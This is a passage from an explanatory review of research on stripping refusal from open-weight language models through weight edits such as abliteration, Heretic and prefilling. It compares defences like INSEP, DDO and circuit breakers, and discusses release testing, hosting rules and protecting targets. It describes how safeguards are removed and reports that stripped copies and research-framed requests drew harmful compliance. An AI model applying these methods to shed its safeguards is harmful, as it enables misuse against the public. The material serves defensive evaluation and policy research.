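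The version of DDO in this test spread its decoys over eight groups to resist repeated removal. The 18% result for Heretic belongs to the basic version, and no single version achieved both figures.

The first round badly damaged three of the protected models. ReFAT's quality score fell from 7.37 to 2.46, so its 3% attack success rate doesn't show that the edited model still refused properly. An attacker gains little from a ruined model but can look for a gentler edit. Heretic apparently found one for ReFAT, reaching 85.3% attack success without the large change in ordinary output that it caused in Triplet.

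To deal with this, Muhamed and colleagues propose counting only attacks that leave the model useful:

constrained success = max *A*(*a*), over attacks *a* with *U*(*a*) ≥ *τ*

Here *A* is the attack success rate, *U* is the attacked model's quality and *τ* is the lowest quality that the attacker will accept. If the attacker accepts a quality score of 6, the success rate for DDO is 65%. At 6.5 it drops to 29%, because the more successful rounds damaged the model too much. For circuit breakers it is 75% at both thresholds. Since the threshold affects some defences more than others, the choice of *τ* can reverse a ranking, and it is safer to publish success and quality for every round.

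The adaptive attack may also be poorly optimised. On the undefended model, its success rate fell from 73% after one round to 34% after four, then rose to 69% after six. Athalye and colleagues treat worse results from a stronger attack than from a weaker one as a warning sign of poor optimisation. A better attack might exceed the 58% to 75% measured here.

### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues tested more models and paid more attention to chance. They compared INSEP with ReFAT, ART, AMRA, circuit breakers, LAT and Booster, which was designed to resist fine-tuning. The eight models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The five attacks were:

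- standard abliteration
- affine concept editing (ACE), which removes the same direction but adds an offset
- self-organising-map ablation (SOM), which removes several directions, each fitted to a different cluster of harmful requests
- Heretic
- prefilling

They trained each defence three times on each model, then ran the first three attacks three times on each trained copy, with different samples of requests. This let them separate random variation in training from random variation in the attack. For each defence and model, they also ran Heretic and prefilling three times each, which brought the total to 33 measurements.

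On Qwen2.5-7B, chance differences between training runs affected AMRA's overall score much more than INSEP's. AMRA scored 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197, so testing a single trained copy could have made it look excellent or useless. INSEP's standard error was 0.016.

The overall score is

score = (1 − *H*) × *B* × min(1, *K*/*K*₀)

*H* is the average harm score across the five attacks, from 0 to 1. *B* is the lowest of three shares: replies that are coherent, replies that address the question, and harmless requests that the model does not refuse. A model that produces gibberish therefore gets a low *B* even if it rarely refuses. *K* is the protected model's score on a general knowledge test, and *K*₀ is the original model's.

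The table shows averages over the eight models, or seven for AMRA, which could not be applied to Phi-4. In the last column, *H* is the harm from the most successful attack on each model instead of the average.

| Defence | Average harm | Score, average attack | Score, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
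| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

The worst-attack column better reflects the risk because attackers can choose their method. LAT's score falls by more than half in that column. LAT almost completely resisted ACE (average harm 0.043) and prefilling (0.003), but harm reached 0.436 under standard abliteration and 0.506 under Heretic. Testing it only with ACE would have suggested near-perfect protection.

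An average score can hide a defence's failure against one attack. Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-7B to find better settings, and one of the best raised the average score from 0.459 to 0.763. The search had selected versions for their resistance to ACE and prefilling, and the improvement did not carry over to standard abliteration, the simplest attack. Abliteration still produced a harm score of 0.824 on that version, slightly above the 0.801 for the undefended model. When scored on the worst attack instead of the average, the tuned version gets only about 0.16.

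### Low harm from broken models

AMRA has the second-lowest average harm in the table and the lowest score for the average attack. On Gemma-2-2B, its harm score was 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. When asked how to make a replica document for a prank, one AMRA model replied that it would provide the document, then produced repetitive nonsense. A harm classifier counts such nonsense as safe.

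LAT failed differently on Llama-3.2-1B, where it refused about 87% of harmless requests. Its harm score was 0.003, and its knowledge score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Its overall score was therefore

(1 − 0.003) × 0.132 × (0.309 / 0.467) ≈ 0.09

The undefended model had a harm score of 0.60 but refused only 6% of harmless requests, which gives 0.40 × 0.94 ≈ 0.38. LAT would have ranked as the best defence on this model if harm were the only measure.

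Muhamed and colleagues found the same problem in a different model. Their LAT-trained Yi-1.5-9B had an attack success rate of zero, but it scored 1.00 out of ten for conversation and fully answered only 0.4% of harmless requests.

Crude measurement can also make a defence look worse than it is. Brugere and colleagues checked 500 replies from an ART model to harmful requests and found 163 which stated that the model did not understand but was happy to help. Phrase-matching counted these as compliance because they contained no standard refusal. When the researchers asked the model to continue or repeated the request, it gave no harmful answer in any of the 163 cases.

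### Defences that did worse than none

Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended version on at least one of the eight models. ART and LAT did so on two models, and ReFAT did so on five.

Damage to the model explains the poor scores of LAT and AMRA, and Booster's result on Mistral-7B, where only about 10% of replies were coherent. ReFAT's models stayed coherent, but attacks on them were more harmful than attacks on the original models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score for prefilling rose from 0.101 without a defence to 0.528 with ReFAT. Retraining may have overwritten some of the model's existing safety training. When Brugere and colleagues added examples of refusing after a prefilled opening, ReFAT's score fell to 0.199, still higher than with no defence.

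ReFAT's developers reported much better results. They have not published their code, so Brugere and colleagues reimplemented the method from the paper and kept its original settings on every model. They did the same for ART and AMRA, with some changes to ART's learning rate. The poor results could come from errors in the reimplementations or from settings that did not suit the new models. This makes them weaker evidence against the methods themselves, although an ordinary developer would face the same difficulties.

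### How much INSEP's win establishes

Brugere and colleagues designed both the benchmark and INSEP, the defence that performed best on it. Three of the five attacks (standard abliteration, ACE and Heretic) start from the difference of means, which INSEP makes uninformative. Heretic was the strongest attack on every undefended model but one of the weakest against INSEP. SOM relies less on that difference and was the strongest attack against INSEP on four of the eight models, but its average harm score there was only 0.113.

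Unlike most of its competitors, INSEP also trains against prefilling. When prefilling is left out of the score, INSEP still comes first on average and on seven of the eight models, with ART slightly ahead on Mistral-7B.

A small change to the attack had a larger effect. The main attacks measure the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, where INSEP reduces the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When attackers could choose among the last five tokens, the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B rose from about 0.15 to 0.33. The researchers then trained INSEP on all five positions, already knowing the attack would use them. This lowered the score to 0.13 but took 500 training steps instead of 150.

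The benchmark does not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the protected model. It also omits DDO and *Bait-and-Recover*, which appeared too late to be included, so there is no direct comparison between INSEP and DDO. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the five attacks because it did not distinguish between the defences, since none of them helped. In the small fine-tuning check, INSEP and the other defences made almost no difference, with harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

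### Why tests of the same defence disagree

Muhamed and colleagues also applied the standard edit to five other models. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | None | Circuit breakers | RepBend | ReFAT | LAT | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
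| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 57.6% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 52.9% | 59.2% | 2.0% |

Circuit breakers almost completely stopped the edit on Llama-3-8B but hardly affected it on Qwen3-8B or Gemma-2-9B. This may be partly because the Llama-3 models came from other researchers' public releases, while Muhamed and colleagues trained the other models themselves and tried three to five settings for each defence. A method's developers usually have more time to find settings that work, and many developers worked on Llama-3.

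However, settings probably do not explain the failure on Qwen models. Brugere and colleagues found that circuit breakers also did not make standard abliteration less harmful on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. On Qwen2.5-7B, the three best versions from their search did no better against it. Two teams have now seen the same failure on a total of three Qwen models, but neither explains what makes these models different.

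Some of the zeros in the table are misleading. LAT had badly damaged both Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen3-8B before the attack. Before any attack, circuit breakers raised the share of harmful requests that Yi-1.5-9B answered from 27.0% to 50.3%. The edit then reduced that share to zero, presumably by damaging the model. An attacker would leave this model unedited, so the relevant figure is 50.3%.

Results can conflict even on the same model. For LAT on Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues measured 45.0% and Xie and colleagues measured 91.0%, both far above the 6.8% result. The teams used different judges, requests and forms of the edit, and perhaps different LAT-trained copies. The copy with the 6.8% result fully answered only about a fifth of harmless requests, so part of its apparent resistance may be because it refuses requests in general.

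DDO has the most consistent results in the table, but its developers tuned it to each model with 30 trial runs, far more than they gave the other methods. They also ran Heretic and the repeated removal only on Llama-3-8B, so it is unknown how DDO would do against those attacks on the other five models.

### What a convincing test needs

A defence's developers should first make a claim that someone else could prove wrong, and "resists abliteration" is too vague to test. Athalye and colleagues ask developers to state exactly what protection they claim and what the attacker knows and can do. For weight editing, a suitable claim might be that the model still refuses 80% of a named set of requests after any edit that lowers its score on a knowledge test by less than five points, provided the attacker has no undefended copy of the model.

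Once a defence is final, people who know how it works should attack it. Against DDO or INSEP, they should choose an edit by its effect on the protected model's answers, without relying on a difference of means. Neither comparison tested the optimisation-based edit that Heretic now uses by default.

Tests of a defence that limit the attacker's computing power need a good reason for the limit. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defences that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day. This matters even more for open-weight models, because one person can break the defence and share the result. A developer can still claim that a defence increases the computing power an attack needs, but should then report how much it needs.

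Results should include the most successful attack on each model, counting "no attack" as an option, and the quality of the attacked model. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues suggest choosing the best attack separately for each image. For language models, the equivalent is to choose the best edit for each request, as Kuo and colleagues did. However, the best single edit better reflects the risk from people who download one copy with its safety training removed.

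Tests also need repeated training runs and several model families, given how much AMRA varied between runs and circuit breakers varied between models. Outside researchers need the protected weights too. Muhamed and colleagues have released their code, but Brugere and colleagues have not released any protected models. Anyone who wants to attack INSEP must first retrain it, so a failure could be blamed on the retraining.

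Even a test that meets all these conditions can miss a weakness, because a failed attack shows only that the defence resisted that particular attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of misleading gradients, and other researchers began to treat the absence of those signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still depend on misleading gradients.

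## Whether newer models are harder to strip of refusal

Heretic's developer reports that direction-based edits usually remove refusals easily from older models but often fail on the latest generation, where the newer optimisation-based edit does best. If this is true in general, safety training may have become harder to remove, though no company has announced that as a goal. The public evidence for the claim was a note in the tool's code repository, with results for a single model. In November 2026, Young published what seems to be the first independent test.

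### Five pairs of releases

Young compared an older and a newer model, each with 22 to 32 billion parameters, from each of four families, and added a pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer models came out 9 to 23 months after the older ones. Young applied three direction-based edits (four for the small pair) and one optimisation-based edit to each model.

For each edit, an automatic search tried 100 versions. Among those that kept the model's behaviour on harmless requests within a fixed KL divergence limit, it chose the one with the fewest refusals on 100 practice requests. Young then gave each chosen model 972 other harmful requests and used the classifier WildGuard to identify refusals. The table shows the share of requests each model refused, with the older model first.

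| Pair | No edit | Direction-based edits (average) | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
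| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

From the older to the newer release, residual refusal changed by −1 to +37 percentage points after direction-based edits and by −26 to +34 points after the optimisation-based edit. The OLMo pair fits the developer's account best, since direction-based edits became much less effective and the optimisation-based edit did not. In the Gemma pair, the optimisation-based edit removed almost all refusal from the newer model, while direction-based edits worked poorly on both models. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against that account, because the optimisation-based edit lost the most effectiveness there. Neither kind of edit was less effective on the newer Mistral model.

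The results behind these averages varied widely between edits. After one direction-based edit, the older OLMo model refused 3.6% of requests and the newer one 65.0%. After another, the rates were 27.3% and 41.7%. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model refused slightly less than the older one after one direction-based edit. Young had predicted that the newer model would keep more refusal after every edit, but this did not hold for any of the four larger pairs.

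One direction-based edit failed on Gemma-4-31B, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. Refusals on the practice requests stayed at or above 98% in every version of this edit whose divergence was less than thirty times the limit. The optimisation-based edit left the same model refusing almost nothing, so testing with the direction-based edit alone would have made the model seem resistant when it was not.

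### Newer models often refuse more to begin with

A newer model can look more resistant simply because it refused more requests before the edit. If an edit lowers every model's refusal rate by 50 percentage points, a model that starts at 70% ends at 20% and one that starts at 90% ends at 40%, even though the edit worked equally well on both.

Young therefore also subtracted the difference between the two unedited models. In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model refused 10.7 points more than the older one after direction-based edits (before rounding), but it had already refused 13.1 points more without any edit:

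10.7 − 13.1 = −2.4 points

By this measure, the newer Qwen model was no harder to strip of refusal with direction-based edits. The adjustment hardly changes the result for the OLMo pair, where the unedited models differed by less than a point.

Subtracting each model's original refusal rate can mislead when an edit removes nearly all refusals. After the optimisation-based edit, both Mistral models refused less than 5% of requests, but the adjusted difference of −18.6 points makes the newer model look much easier to strip. This difference mostly reflects the newer model's higher refusal rate before the edit.

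Young also calculated the share of the original model's refusals that remained after editing. After direction-based edits, this share was 43 points higher for the newer OLMo model and about six points higher for the newer of the larger Qwen models. The two measures therefore show the Qwen change going in opposite directions, but on both it is small enough to be chance.

### How much one run can show

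The search for the best edit is partly random, and Young ran it once for each edit of the larger models and twice for each edit of the small Qwen pair. Residual refusal differed between the two runs for all ten combinations of Qwen model and edit, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2.

In the first run, the newer small model kept 14 points more refusal than the older one after the optimisation-based edit and 17 points more after direction-based edits. In the second run, the two models kept the same amount of refusal after the optimisation-based edit, but the newer one kept 29 points more after direction-based edits. The first run gives the developer's claim little support and the second supports it strongly, although both tested the same models.

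Young used these repeats to estimate how much the larger models' results might vary. The standard deviation for one edited model was 9.2 points. Comparing two models combines the variation in both, so the standard deviation of the difference is

√2 × 9.2 ≈ 13 points

A difference therefore has to exceed about 26 points, or two standard deviations, to be distinguishable from chance. Five of the 16 comparisons between older and newer models in the larger pairs showed a difference that large.

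This calculation assumes that results vary by the same amount at every level of refusal, but a refusal rate near zero has little room to vary. Under Young's alternative assumption, the standard deviation peaks at about 21 points at 50% refusal and is only half a point for the version of Gemma-4-31B with a refusal rate of 0.6%. The ten repeats fit both assumptions about equally well.

When results were averaged over direction-based edits, OLMo's increase was the only unadjusted change that stood out under both assumptions. But it no longer stands out if the true variation is at the upper end of the range consistent with the repeats under the alternative assumption. The estimates also come from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models may vary more or less.

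### The choice of requests and judge

Of the 972 test requests, 772 came from four public test sets. The other 200 came from a collection of requests for malicious code that Young had helped to compile. In the Gemma pair, the two sources gave opposite answers. After direction-based edits, the newer model refused 49.3 points more of the code requests than the older one, but 6.8 points fewer of the public ones. Weighted by the number of requests, the overall change is

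(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7 points

On the public sets alone, the newer Gemma would look slightly easier to strip. The OLMo increase appears in both sources, but it is only about five points for the code requests, which many of the edited models never refused.

Developers may have trained newer models on the requests in public test sets, or on similar ones, which would raise refusal rates on those tests without making the models harder to edit.

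The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. Heretic counts a reply as a refusal if one of 33 stock phrases appears near the beginning, and its search favours edits that lower this count. Although this count matches WildGuard's on average, it was significantly higher for 14 of Young's 42 edited models and significantly lower for 11. After the optimisation-based edit of Gemma-4-31B, phrase-matching classified 22.3% of replies as refusals, while WildGuard classified 0.6% as refusals.

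A likely reason is that the phrase list includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which can appear in a warning attached to an otherwise compliant answer. When Young applied the list to whole replies, it counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard on average.

This disagreement can reverse a conclusion about newer models. In three of the four larger pairs, the optimisation-based edit appeared to leave more refusal on the newer model than on the older one when refusals were counted by phrase on the practice requests, but less when WildGuard classified replies to the test requests. The difference in requests may explain part of this. Nobody has checked the disputed replies by hand, so it is not certain which method is right.

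WildGuard might also be biased toward OLMo, because both come from the Allen Institute for AI and share some training data. But a second judge, from Alibaba, measured a 32-point increase for OLMo after direction-based edits, compared with WildGuard's 37, so the choice of judge does not explain the result.

Counting harmful answers instead of refusals changes the result for the larger Qwen pair. According to one classifier, the newer model gave fewer harmful answers than the older one after every edit, as Young had originally predicted. But the test cut off replies after 512 tokens, and the newer model often reached that limit. After one direction-based edit, 77% of its replies reached the limit, compared with 45% of the older model's. Some of the newer model's answers may have seemed harmless only because they were cut off.

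### Stripped copies already in circulation

Young also tested eight stripped versions of five of the study's models, all published by other people. Four of the eight refused significantly less often than Young's best version of the same model. A public copy of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7% of the test requests, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%.

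On harmless requests, the four copies differed from the original models about twice as much as Young's best versions did. But their average scores on five capability tests fell by less than one point, so the greater change in behaviour did little practical harm. Of the other four public copies, two did about as well as Young's best versions and two did worse.

Olmo-3.1-32B has the best evidence of resistance in Young's study, yet anyone can download a copy that refuses almost nothing. The residual refusal that Young measured is therefore an upper limit on what will survive in practice, because people who publish stripped models can search for longer, accept a larger change in behaviour and keep only their best result. Young's searches took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit of one of the larger models and 81 minutes for an optimisation-based edit, on a single graphics processor,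 so repeating them takes little compute.

The public copies also cast doubt on the Qwen result that contradicts the developer. Someone else had applied the optimisation-based edit to Qwen3.8-27B with the same default settings, and that copy refused 26.4% of requests, compared with 40.4% for Young's. If Young's search had found a version that refused as rarely, the increase in refusals from the older Qwen model would have been 20 percentage points instead of 34.

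### Possible causes

Heretic's switch to an optimisation-based edit supports the co-evolution argument only if changes in safety training made direction-based edits fail.

Young did not measure how refusal training differed between releases. One possible explanation for the OLMo result is that the newer release was trained on refusals with more varied wording. Labunets found that such variety can spread refusal over more directions in a small OLMo-2 model. Developers could have introduced it without intending to make the model resist editing. OLMo's training data are public, so other researchers could check whether refusals became more varied between the two releases.

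The evidence is better for one architectural feature. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each module's output before adding it to the residual stream, multiplying different coordinates by different amounts. This can undo part of a direction-based edit.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the refusal direction weights them equally. An edited module outputs (3, −3), which has no component along that direction because the two numbers cancel. If rescaling then doubles the second number, the residual stream receives (3, −6). The numbers no longer cancel, so part of the output lies along the refusal direction again.

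Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for this effect. Residual refusal fell by 3.1 points on the older OLMo model and 7.5 points on the newer one, which reduced the gap between them from 61.4 to 57.0 points. Rescaling therefore explains little of the OLMo gap for that edit, though Young did not correct the other two. The correction lowered refusal by 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B, but the corrected edit also badly damaged the model's abilities, and some of the fall may have come from making the edit stronger.

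The effects of other architectural changes on removing refusal remain untested. The newer Qwen models use a different kind of attention in most of their layers, and most layers in Olmo-3.1-32B can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text.

Later layers may also compensate for an edit. Young cites 2023 research in which a language model's later layers partly made up for the loss of an earlier component. A newer model that compensates more strongly would keep more of its refusal after losing the same direction, but Young did not measure this compensation.

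Reasoning may also make newer models harder to strip of refusal. Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them another chance to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared the refusal direction at the end of the prompt with the one in the chain of thought and found that they generally had little in common, so an edit based on one might leave the other in place. Removing the direction found in the chain of thought also tended to lower scores on difficult reasoning tests, so stripping refusal from a reasoning model could do more damage to its abilities. Young switched reasoning off, so that study may understate how well newer models resist editing when reasoning is on.

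### Evidence from other models

No other study has compared releases in this way, but some have applied the same edit to many models. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested one direction-based method on 24 open-weight models from ten developers, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. Some models lost most of their refusals and others hardly changed. The type of safety training and the architecture were the best predictors of the result, and size did not predict it.

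This agrees with Young's finding that resistance depends on the particular model. It does not separate the effect of safety training from that of architecture, since the models differed in both. Hadetskyi and colleagues work for a security company that wants models without refusals for authorised hacking. They counted refusals by matching phrases. They used a standard edit instead of searching for the best one for each model, so a model that resisted it may still be vulnerable to a better-tuned edit.

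Qwen3-14B resisted the edit by Agnihotri and colleagues but not the one by Russinovich. Russinovich also removed most refusals from Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, two of the newer models in Young's study, after applying his own defence to them. That defence was not designed to preserve refusal, so these results suggest that neither model's own safety training is hard to remove.

Older models have also sometimes been hard to strip of refusal. Young cites two reports that single-direction edits had little effect on Gemma 2 models, and a third that such an edit was enough for Gemma-2-9B. Young also cites a 2026 study of attack prompts in which safety did not improve steadily from one Gemma release to the next. Two releases per family are too few to establish a trend, so testing the developer's claim properly would require repeated searches on each of several successive releases per family.

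## What defenders can do outside the weights

No published defence has reliably kept a model refusing harmful requests when an attacker can change its weights. A developer can still measure what its model could do without refusal and use the result to decide whether and when to publish the weights. After release, hosting platforms can slow the spread of copies that have had refusal removed, and the likely targets of misuse can protect themselves.

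### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have often assessed the risk of a release by reporting how often the model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this misses the risk from determined attackers, who will modify the model before using it. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could.

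They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's reinforcement-learning system, which few attackers could match. They trained one version only to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.

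Two other versions learned dangerous skills as well. For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions and web searching. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, many from security competitions.

The researchers compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals.

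On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on one, by one point, and scored lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web access. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

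Training the model for hacking made little difference, because the original had never refused these tasks and failed mostly through general weaknesses such as poor time management. Every version scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would risk detection doing so on a live system.

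OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how these results informed the release. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

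Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. However, their comparison with rival open-weight models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss-120b added, because they did not fine-tune those models.

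Published weights remain available after a developer's worst-case test results go out of date. Someone in 2027 can apply that year's training methods and tools to weights from 2025, so the developer needs a wide margin between the worst case it measures and the level it considers unacceptable.

### Comparing a release with earlier ones

A developer that asks only whether its model is more dangerous than existing ones can contribute to a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one before it, and every developer considers three points negligible. After ten releases, the best score has risen by 30 points. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

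Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a similar test for its Inkling models in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case abilities, ran its own safety tests, and gave four outside organisations early access. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use, a risk that comparing test scores could miss. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of the smaller Inkling model until it had finished testing.

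Governments have also tested models before their weights were released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published that model's weights. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, so the result also suggests what a copy with the safeguards removed could do. But the agencies tested the version on Moonshot's servers, and further training might make a downloaded copy more dangerous.

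### Releasing a model in stages

If a model looks too dangerous to publish, its developer can keep the weights private or release the model gradually. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

Thinking Machines proposes to first give a limited group access to a model on its own servers, then offer the public monitored access, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Users could also fine-tune a model while its weights stay on those servers. This would give them much of the freedom of an open-weight model, but the company could still monitor their use and cut off access. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

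A developer can withdraw a model until its weights are public. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled it within days, after the US government restricted foreign nationals' access. Such an order could not switch off downloaded copies of a model. The shutdown also had a drawback, because the same model could help people defend computer systems. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that security experts warned the restriction could backfire.

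Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 were temporary. After a two-week delay, it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, too late to influence the release.

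Staging also controls only one developer's model. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview could not stop Z.ai from publishing a comparable one.

### Rules for hosting stripped models

Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, someone who removes a model's refusals has not necessarily designed it for any of these purposes. Hugging Face can moderate other models case by case, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary of the platform's rules. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that their models will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Read strictly, this duty could cover many general-purpose models whose refusals have been removed.

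Enforcement has been inconsistent. In October, Hugging Face removed one uploader's stripped version of GLM-5.3, but another stripped version of the model from the same uploader stayed on the site. Other uploaders also advertised their models for offensive hacking, and those models stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

A platform that relies on names and tags will miss models whose uploaders describe them discreetly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a way to find them through the links between models, such as which ones people have fine-tuned or merged to make others. Starting from a small set of labelled examples, this method identified more than 11,000 uncensored models. A platform could use something similar, but would still have to decide which models to remove.

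Removed files can also reappear elsewhere. After the platform Civitai banned image models that imitated real people in 2025, its users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Language models stripped of their safety training are just as easy to copy. A takedown can therefore make a model harder for casual users to find, but it won't stop someone who already has the file or knows where to look.

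### Testing for help with terrorism

In July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism reported a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests covering 26 of roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. The models fully refused 57% of requests and answered another 15% with a warning followed by the harmful content.

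When Tech Against Terrorism's testers claimed to be doing research instead of planning harm, the share of requests that the models answered rose from 17% to 42%. Two of the 27 models were copies stripped of their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism considers its results a minimum, because it asked each question once, in English, and did not try again after a refusal.

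The organisation's director recommends that developers try to remove their own models' safeguards before releasing the models openly, and that they publish the results. If removal succeeds and the model is highly capable, the director suggests a controlled release or no release. Judging by published attacks, removal would nearly always succeed, so the decision would depend mainly on the model's capability.

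The director knew of no major open-weight release that had come with such a test. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b comes close. OpenAI reported removing almost all of the model's refusals, but it used fine-tuning and did not test abliteration.

Tech Against Terrorism also wants governments to track the circulation of stripped models, and its director wants companies that run models for others to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale. Such checks could work for the largest models, because a copy is useless without the hardware to run it. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill about 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. A model a tenth as large would need only five. Someone could also offer a large stripped model as a service from a country that does not require the checks.

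### Protecting the targets

Some protections work no matter which model an attacker uses, so they do not depend on controlling copies of the weights. For example, when a software company fixes a flaw, the fix stops attacks on that flaw by people, closed models and models stripped of their safety training. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, wherever the customer got the instructions.

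An attack also usually takes several steps. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a web page that could steal visitors' files through a flaw in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. Firefox's developer could fix the flaw, and security software could block the page.

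These protections take time and labour. A fix protects only the computers that receive it, and Lambert cites a report that a rush of serious flaws in October 2026 had strained the people who respond to attacks. Defenders also have little to intercept when the harm lies in the conversation itself, such as when a model encourages someone who is considering violence.

Open-weight models can help with this work. Thinking Machines gives the example of a team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws and won a US government contest for automated cyber defence. OpenAI has also fine-tuned its gpt-oss models to classify content for safety systems.

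### The case for open models

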